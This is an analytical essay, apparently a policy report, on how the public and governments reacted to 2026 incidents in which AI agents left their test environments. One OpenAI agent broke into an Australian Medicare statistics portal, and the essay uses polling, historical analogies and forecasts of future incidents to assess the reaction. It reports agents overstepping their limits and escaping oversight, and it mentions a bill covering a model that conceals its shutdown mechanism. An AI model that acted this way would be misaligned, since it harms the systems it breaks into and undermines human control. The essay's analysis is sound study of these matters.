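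In late September, Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. This is the "rogue AI" case that Bhardwaj cites, though the details are less alarming than that phrase suggests. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) explains that OpenAI was running an internal test in which the agent had to find out how much Australia spends on medicines. The agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Patient records are on a separate system, and the government found no evidence that the agent had reached them.

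Australian officials had more to complain about in how OpenAI notified them. The agent entered the portal on 18 June, and OpenAI says it discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August. It waited another 30 days to tell the Australian government, and did so through a general public inbox. Stone points out that OpenAI had staff and registered lobbyists in the country who knew how to reach ministers. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had also met the deputy prime minister before the notice arrived, though the minister said he did not know what Altman knew at the time.

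Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, called the same day for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents, but noted that most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. The count is therefore a poor measure of damage, though it does show how much the companies failed to notice at the time. Stone adds that even an unsuccessful attempt can create work for a security team.

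### Why July drew more attention than Mexico

The Mexican breaches did more damage than the July incidents but caused less uproar. Digital Spirits gives two reasons for this. An AI that escapes from its makers is a better story because it resembles science fiction. Also, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the July incidents themselves and stressed their importance, while lesser-known security firms supplied most of the details about Mexico.

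The November campaign is a problem for the second explanation, because Anthropic also announced it prominently and newspapers put it on their front pages, yet the US government did very little. Signal value probably accounts for some of the difference. Spies and thieves have always used the best tools they could get, so people could take the Chinese campaign as news that hackers had acquired a better one. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, did something their makers had not intended and at first did not know about. Like a small reactor accident, that suggests those in charge do not control the risk.

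Later reports made OpenAI look worse. Stone cites a New York Times article reporting that employees had warned, months before the break-in, that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. This matters because Burns and colleagues found that perceived incompetence can increase an event's impact more than casualties do, and there were no casualties at Hugging Face.

The timing also helped, because officials were already treating the most powerful models as a security problem when the news arrived. In June the US government had ordered reviews of such models before their release, Anthropic had been forced to withdraw two of its own, and OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The victims in Mexico were also foreign to the American politicians who complained in August. These explanations all come after the fact, and there are too few incidents to choose between them.

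It is also uncertain whether most of the public heard about the break-in, as they must have for it to count as a salient harmful use. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes a September poll in which 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Someone could have followed that news without hearing of Hugging Face.

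### What repeated questions show

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only if they ask the same question before and after the event. Five organisations have repeated a general question about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives results for a question that Pew Research Center has asked since 2021. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two surveys of largely the same people. Gallup asks a similar question, as does Ipsos in its polls for Reuters. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives September results for a question that Quinnipiac also asked in its March poll of the same title.

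| Survey | Answer | Earlier result | Latest result | Latest interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (2025) | 52% | 22–28 June |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the country over ten years will be negative | 42% (February–March) | 39% | 16 June–19 July |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% | 2026, dates not given |
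| Reuters | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% | 17–20 September |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 55% (March) | 53% | 24–27 September |

Most of these results can't measure the reaction to OpenAI's admission on 21 July. Pew published its results in August but had finished its interviews more than three weeks before the admission. Annenberg finished two days before it. Gallup's article doesn't include the dates of its 2026 survey. Both Ipsos results come from after the admission, so the three-point rise between them could at most reflect something that happened later, and it is within the margin of error.

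That leaves Quinnipiac, which ran one poll well before July and one well after. The margin of error for the difference between them is about 4.8 points.

The observed share who expect AI to harm their daily lives fell by 2 points, but the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. A large increase is therefore very unlikely.

The large increase came earlier, in the year before March 2026. The Chinese hacking campaign became public during that year, but so did much other news about AI, and the two polls contain no evidence linking the rise to the campaign.

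Quinnipiac's result still doesn't prove that the incidents changed nothing. The question was about day-to-day life, and people who fear that an AI might attack a power grid may also expect it to help them write letters. Opinion could also have improved between March and July and then worsened again. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, gives a different impression. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also describes growing concern, in a month when the public had just heard a series of new warnings about AI.

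The longer American trend differs sharply by political ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in recent polling, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If the incidents had alarmed everyone, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless something else reassured them by about the same amount.

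### Why the polls seem to disagree

In the same fortnight of September, 39% of Americans told Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society, and 53% told Quinnipiac that it would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The 14-point difference doesn't show that opinion worsened within a week, because Ipsos asked about society now and Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives in future. Ipsos respondents were also less likely to take a side. Only 11% called the impact positive, and those who chose neither positive nor negative were unsure or did not answer, whereas 87% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose harm or good.

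Support for slowing AI down varies just as much between polls. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted companies to slow the development of powerful AI and another 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate its safety, for a total of 77%. In the Ipsos poll, only 55% said that slowing development would be good, though just 13% said it would be bad. Quinnipiac offered four speeds, which makes slowing down look like the moderate option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, similarly finds that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll wanted a halt only until a safety evaluation, so perhaps few of them wanted to give AI up.

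Competition with China is an even clearer example. When Ipsos made people choose, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than keeping a lead over other countries, and 23% chose the lead. Yet Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China. Most people evidently want both, and the polls differ because only Ipsos asked people to rank them.

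AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, published on 9 September 2026, covers AI as one of the things that make it harder to know which information is true. It doesn't measure fear of AI, so it can't show how people reacted to the break-ins. Its finding that fewer than half of American adults trust information from government agencies is more relevant, because it suggests that official reassurance about AI may persuade few people.

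Quinnipiac's pollsters also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. After two months of news about agents, 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents. Quinnipiac has no earlier result for comparison, so the 33% may already include an effect of the break-ins. People who chose humans may also be very worried about agents. But the order is reasonable, because the attacker in Mexico had done far more harm than any agent that left a test.

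### Jobs, data centres and the elections

Americans had other reasons to dislike AI before July, most obviously the fear of losing jobs. Pew found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The public also distrusted AI companies' motives. In CBS News (2026), a poll from mid-May, 78% said the companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share said they were trying to give themselves more power. Most also said the companies were trying to advance science and medicine.

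In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in June 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%. The rise among young adults came before OpenAI's admission, so the admission can't have caused it. Young adults had also become much more pessimistic about jobs, with 73% now expecting fewer of them. But about as many middle-aged people expect fewer jobs, and their concern did not rise in the same way, so pessimism about jobs can't fully explain the rise either.

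The anger over data centres is easier to separate from the incidents. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between its two surveys, both of which ended before the admission. Opposition rose by nearly the same amount among the 1,241 people interviewed both times. People's expectations of AI's effect on the country did not clearly change over the same months. Opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll cited electricity costs most often, followed by water use and noise.

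By late September, 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed a data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. Chance would not easily explain a rise that large. The break-ins happened between the two polls, but it is doubtful that they caused the rise, because Annenberg's surveys found an even larger one that was over by mid-July.

The midterm elections of 3 November make all the September results harder to interpret. Claims Journal reports that many candidates from both parties were running against the expansion of AI, and voters who heard them may have become more hostile to AI without knowing about any break-in. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. That gap might reflect attitudes to President Trump, who has made AI central to his economic plans, as much as attitudes to AI.

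Company insiders also gave warnings. Early in September a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow the development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal attributes that promise partly to fears caused by the break-ins. If so, the warnings were one of the ways news of the break-ins reached people who had never heard of Hugging Face, rather than a separate cause of public worry.

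### What governments did

American politicians reacted to OpenAI's admission within two weeks. On 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all its data on the incident. The attorneys general called the event "unprecedented and alarming", although Digital Spirits listed precedents for it. On 7 August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that "we cannot wait for a more consequential incident" and called for federal standards for testing, rules on containment and a duty to disclose incidents.

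These letters did not immediately produce a federal rule. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the break-in on 26 August, but that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. A month later Marcus complained that the Trump administration had not investigated, issued a statement or ordered a recall.

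Three days after that complaint, on 29 September, President Trump announced an agreement with the leaders of AI companies. The companies accepted voluntary measures, including outside assessments of their models and stricter internal controls, and the government imposed no new rules. According to Claims Journal, Trump wanted AI to spread unhindered, and he opposed slowing data centre construction because he thought doing so would endanger the American lead over China.

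The public apparently wanted something firmer. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported *requiring* AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and only 9% opposed it. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, which makes an agreement that relies on their cooperation harder to defend. But support for regulation was already high before July. In March, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, so the incidents did not create the demand, though they may have made it harder for politicians to ignore.

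The European Union had stronger powers ready. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that make them. Legislators had set that date long before OpenAI's test, so the law already existed when the incidents opened a policy window. But the act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, so it may not cover some of the tests in which the agents got out.

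The Australian government brought in the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, to help investigate. Stone describes growing anger among officials, who felt that OpenAI had been managing them instead of telling them the full story. Nobody could tell him what the investigation had cost. Stone wants the law to require companies to disclose such incidents, because companies now hold nearly all the evidence a victim would need. OpenAI has since published its own framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, but the framework is voluntary, so the company could abandon it when the news is embarrassing.

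### Whether people used AI less

Americans' use of AI grew quickly in 2025. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) finds that the share of adults who used it daily for personal activities rose from 14% in April to 21% in November, while the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. The Chinese campaign became public that November, too late to have much influence on the last survey. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% had used AI and 23% used it regularly, even though 58% had little or no trust in it.

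In Annenberg's surveys, the share of respondents who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% in February–March 2026 to 16% in June–July, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Both changes exceed the margin of error, which is about four points for a difference. School holidays might explain some of this, but daily use also fell among people over 65, from 17% to 11%. OpenAI's admission can't have caused the decline, because it came after the last interview. If the second survey had been done in August, the same decline would have looked like good evidence of a backlash.

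The Rutgers survey of July and August comes closest to measuring the public reaction after the admission. It found a rise in the share of people who had ever used a major AI tool, but that figure can't show whether anyone stopped. A person who tried ChatGPT once in 2025 and gave it up after the break-in still counts as having used it, so the figure would hardly fall even during a boycott. The previous measurement was also twenty months earlier, so most of the growth may have happened well before July.

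NORC measured AI use at work eight months before the admission, so its figures are a baseline for businesses. It counted employees who use AI, not firms that have bought it. Neither NORC nor Rutgers separates agents from chatbots in these results. A company could respond to the break-ins by barring agents from acting on its computers while its staff kept using chatbots for drafting and research, so total use might keep rising even if firms had rejected agents.

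A boycott would in any case be an odd response to most of these incidents, because the agents that left their test environments were working for the companies that made them, not for customers. Hugging Face and the Australian government could not have kept OpenAI's agents out of their systems by refusing to buy its products. Like people who live near a reactor, they can object to the technology but cannot opt out of the risk.

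## What the case histories predict for the next AI agent incident

The AI agents that escaped their tests in 2026 injured nobody, and Americans do not seem to have become much more afraid of AI as a result. Among people who expect a more damaging incident, some think it would finally bring regulation, some think the public would misunderstand it, and some think it could destroy confidence in AI altogether. Others argue that the histories of reactors and potatoes are a poor guide to AI.

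### Whether a disaster would bring regulation

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told NDTV that an AI company's chief executive, whom he did not name, had called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because it would get governments to regulate. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell adds that the executive does not expect governments to step in before such a disaster.

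*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an online forum post, defends a similar prediction against the objection that COVID killed millions but hardly changed pandemic policy. The post argues that a pandemic is a natural event, whereas people can blame an industry for a reactor accident. It predicts that a large AI disaster would have effects like those of the 11 September attacks, with new agencies, bigger budgets and some poorly targeted measures.

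The post's main example, that Three Mile Island made new American reactors uneconomic, is weak because orders had collapsed before the accident. The point about blame is better, though blame can also limit the response. When California suspended Cruise's permits, Waymo kept its own. Having someone to blame may therefore make rules more likely while making people less likely to condemn the whole technology.

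Replies to the post also warn that governments may restrict the wrong thing. Nuclear regulators put heavy requirements on power stations while nuclear-armed countries kept their weapons. The equivalent for AI would be limiting what the public can buy while companies keep developing stronger models in private.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he recalls advising colleagues in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He argued that if they could not get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more dangerous to study them, they had little hope of restraining AI, which has far more money behind it. When he wrote the essay, he thought they had achieved almost nothing.

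COVID is a doubtful test, because nobody has proved that the virus came from a laboratory. Two years was also a short time to wait for governments to respond. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding such research in China and some other countries, and to suspend the most dangerous work in the United States until new rules were ready. Commenters on the essay add that governments sometimes act well without a disaster, as they did before 2000 over the Y2K computer bug.

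### Whether the public would understand the warning

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think hoping for a disaster is both callous and a mistake. In their view, an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. They imagine an AI that controls intensive care machines killing several thousand patients, while one hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest.

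This is an objection to the first premise, that people take the event as evidence about the technology. The case histories partly support the objection. BSE had prepared British shoppers to believe that officials could be wrong about food, and after the Columbine massacre people blamed everything from guns to popular music. But the Swedes who voted Green after Chernobyl could probably object to fallout on their land without a theory of reactor safety.

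Preparing the public for an incident can also reduce its effect. People who already had clear views on GM food mostly interpreted news to fit them, so if a campaign persuades people beforehand, the incident can change fewer minds. The campaigners' theory that preparation strengthens the reaction is also hard to disprove, since they can explain any weak reaction by saying that people were not ready.

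People who take a warning seriously may respond by moving faster rather than more cautiously. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Americans worried about Soviet missiles, and within a year Congress had passed a law to spend heavily on education in science and other subjects. An AI attack that Americans blamed on China could likewise lead the United States to develop AI faster.

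### The Hindenburg comparison

Michael Wooldridge compares a possible AI disaster to the loss of the Hindenburg. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) gives two of his examples of what might cause one, a lethal software update for self-driving cars and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. Either could permanently damage public trust, and Wooldridge predicts that something similar will happen because companies are rushing products to market. However, according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he stressed that his February lecture was not a critique of AI.

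The Hindenburg fits the first three premises better than almost any other case. It caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937 and burned for less than 40 seconds. Of the 97 people aboard, 62 survived, but newsreel cameras filmed the fire, and many people still recognise the radio reporter's cry of "Oh, the humanity". Nicholas writes in *The Hindenburg Disaster and the End of the Airship Era* that the footage had an immense impact and that the industry never recovered.

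The comparison is much weaker on adoption, because airships had so little adoption left to lose. *Rivals in the sky*, a thesis on airships and aeroplanes, argues that airships had no realistic prospect of widespread use after 1918. From then on, no more than four were flying at once, while aeroplanes numbered in the thousands. A museum curator quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *What Really Felled the Hindenburg?* (2017) agrees that the age of the rigid airship had already passed.

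Germany kept building airships for a time after the Hindenburg fire. Its last large one, Graf Zeppelin II, first flew in September 1938. The makers wanted to fill it with helium, which does not burn, but the United States refused to sell them any after Germany annexed Austria. The airship flew with hydrogen instead and never carried paying passengers. Germany scrapped it in 1940.

Defenders of the Hindenburg comparison can reply that airships still had one good market in 1937, carrying passengers across the Atlantic. But aeroplanes began regular transatlantic passenger service in 1939, so the fire may have deprived airships of about two years of business rather than ended the use of a thriving technology. For AI to decline as airships did, something else would have to be nearly ready to do its work better. Wooldridge's examples might do great harm to robotaxis or an airline, but they would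 give people little reason to stop using a chatbot to draft letters.

### Whether AI is too different to compare

Some writers on AI risk think all these comparisons are wrong. They argue that politicians could wait for a disaster like Chernobyl before acting because a reactor accident was unlikely to kill them. An AI might kill everyone, so these writers think politicians who understood this would treat it like the threat of war and would not need a disaster first. They point out that governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had tested one.

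But the governments that recognised it tried to build the bomb. After the war, the American Baruch Plan would have had countries hand all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, according to one of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Politicians who fear a technology can be more afraid of a rival having it.

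Hatz also collects more ordinary objections to the nuclear analogy, including that AI has many uses, is digital and hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is worthwhile. This is a good defence of using history to find policy ideas, but it gives less support to a forecast of public reaction, which depends on the causes of that reaction being similar for both technologies.

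Four differences between AI and the earlier technologies matter most for such a forecast. The first two make wholesale rejection less likely. First, more than a billion people already use AI, so they can weigh the news against their own experience, as most British shoppers could not with GM food. However, people who use chatbots do not necessarily trust agents. Second, AI serves many purposes, so a person can refuse to give an agent access to a bank account but keep using AI to translate.

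AI also changes within months, so the company may have replaced the faulty model before investigators finish their work. The company could then argue more easily that the problem is over, but the new model would not yet have a safety record. Finally, only a few firms supply the most capable models, so a government can act against them quickly, as the American government did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But a regulator may hesitate to suspend a model that thousands of hospitals and banks rely on, and a fault in that model could affect all of them.

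### Eight factors from the earlier cases

The histories suggest eight things to check about a new incident. None has strong support.

| Factor | Best supporting case | Why the support is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | People rated nuclear power high on dread and wanted strict rules for it | The same people gave both answers |
| Visible victims | Fear of self-driving cars rose by ten points after Elaine Herzberg's death | Britain rejected GM food without any known victims |
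| Clear attribution | Governments traced Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor and agreed on treaties within months | The treaties asked little of them |
| Benefit felt by users | British people's sense of GM food's benefits fell and did not recover | American shoppers gained no more but did not reject it |
| Separability | Gene-editing treatments continued after the scandal over edited babies | Nobody measured American opinion of treatment beforehand |
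| Ease of doing without | British food companies could replace GM soya with ordinary soya | Germany gave up reactors that had supplied over a fifth of its electricity |
| Prior trust | BSE damaged confidence in food officials before the GM scare | British shoppers accepted GM cheese during much of the BSE crisis |
| Proposals ready | Germany revived an old plan to close its reactors after Fukushima | Someone who knows that a law passed can usually find an earlier proposal |

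With eight factors and six technologies, it is possible to explain almost any outcome afterwards. The most useful factors for prediction are separability, how easily people can do without the technology, and whether proposals are ready, because people can check these before an incident.

The Russian news agency АПН (2026), in *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке*, describes a bipartisan bill already proposed in the United States that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or limit their models. It would apply when a loss of control involved at least 10 deaths, more than $100 million in damage, or an attempt by the model to conceal its shutdown mechanism.

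### Three imagined incidents

If an agent broke into several companies and a government department, copied files and injured nobody, the incident would closely resemble those of 2026 but would probably alarm people less. In the earlier air taxi example, the first crash raised the estimated risk elevenfold, but a second one soon afterwards would less than double it, from 1.1 accidents in five years to 2.1. People can therefore become more worried even though each new incident shocks them less. The bill would not apply to this incident if the damage stayed below $100 million and the model did not conceal its shutdown mechanism.

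Suppose an agent takes an average of $3,000 from each of 40,000 bank accounts. The $120 million total would meet the bill's threshold, but only if the agent was out of control. If a thief directed it, the case would be an ordinary crime committed with a new tool. Either way, thousands of victims would be angry, and customers could easily stop letting agents make payments while still using chatbots.

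Banks would probably act before the public did, much as grain buyers reacted to StarLink before most Americans had heard of it. The public's anger might depend on whether customers got their money back. American law generally protects customers against transfers they did not authorise, but not when they gave someone access to the account and that person made the transfer. If banks applied this exception to AI agents, customers could lose their savings and stay angry for a long time. If customers were refunded promptly, the same incident would become a dispute between companies.

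The effect of the third incident, in which an agent disables a hospital's computers and patients die, is the hardest to predict. Dread would be high. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 73% of Americans were already concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But it might be difficult to show which patients died because of the agent. In September 2020, ransomware disabled a hospital in Düsseldorf, and a woman died after an ambulance had to take her to another city. German prosecutors could not show that the delay had killed her.

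Suppose that 20 patients die at the hospital in a normal week and 29 die in the week of the failure. The excess is nine, one short of the bill's threshold. If deaths vary randomly around the usual average, 29 or more would occur in about one week in 30 even without a failure. Investigators might conclude from medical records that particular patients died for lack of treatment, but that could take months. A clear log of the agent's actions would help show who caused the failure, but not which patients died because of it.

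The reaction would also depend on whose agent it was. If the hospital had bought it, other hospitals might switch theirs off. If it came from outside, hospitals could not protect themselves by refusing to buy one, and would have more reason to demand rules for the company that made it.

The table gives predictions for the United States, assuming that each incident becomes national news. The percentages are judgements, not calculations. "General opinion" means the share of respondents who say AI does more harm than good, measured with the same question shortly before the incident and within three months after it.

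| Incident | Measure | Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Attitudes | General opinion worsens by less than 5 points | 80% | Two pollsters find a larger rise |
| Break-in | Rules | Congress passes no binding law in response within a year | 85% | It passes one, and the sponsors cite the incident |
| Break-in | Adoption | Total AI use is higher a year later | 90% | Total use falls |
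| Bank thefts | Attitudes | Willingness to let agents make payments falls by at least 10 points | 75% | It falls by less |
| Bank thefts | Rules | Financial regulators issue binding rules on agent payments within a year | 65% | They issue only advice |
| Bank thefts | Adoption | Agent payments fall for at least three months, but chatbot use does not | 70% | Agent payments soon recover, or chatbot use falls too |
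| Hospital deaths | Attitudes | General opinion worsens by at least 5 points, and at least half of the change fades within a year | 55% | There is a smaller change, or most of it remains |
| Hospital deaths | Rules | Congress or a state passes a binding law in response within 18 months | 65% | Only voluntary commitments follow |
| Hospital deaths | Adoption | Some hospitals suspend similar agents, but total AI use is higher a year later | 80% | Hospitals carry on as before, or total use falls |

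Even if all three incidents happened and the percentages were right, about two of the nine predictions would be wrong. The hospital predictions also assume that investigators identify the agent within a few weeks. If they took a year, a change in general opinion would be much less likely.

### How far the reaction of 2026 fits

The events of 2026 fit the predictions for a break-in, but this is a weak test because the outcome was already known. Someone who relied on signal value in June 2026 would probably have predicted more alarm than the polls found. Perhaps most people never heard about the break-ins, or perhaps they had already made up their minds about AI, but the polling data isn't enough to tell which.

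The case histories fit the regulatory response less closely. The White House agreement of September was voluntary, as the histories suggest it would be after an incident without injuries, but politicians were also responding to warnings from inside the industry. The public wanted more than a voluntary agreement. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers, so the result is not simply a reaction to runaway agents.

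That poll also found that few Americans think either main party has an advantage in handling AI. After a hospital disaster, both parties might therefore compete to propose the stricter law, or they might leave AI alone because neither would be sure of winning votes with it.

One later poll appears to contradict the prediction about attitudes. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports on an Ipsos poll published on 21 October. In another Ipsos poll a month earlier, only 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society. A rise from 39% to a majority in a month would be large, but the two polls can establish it only if they used the same question.

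The prediction about adoption is still largely untested, because the main surveys of AI use do not separate agents from chatbots. Researchers could prepare for the next incident by choosing their survey questions now. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to study how trust in AI, AI companies and the government relates to support for slowing or banning some kinds of AI. If researchers asked the same people such questions before and after an incident, they could learn whether those who already distrusted the companies reacted most strongly.
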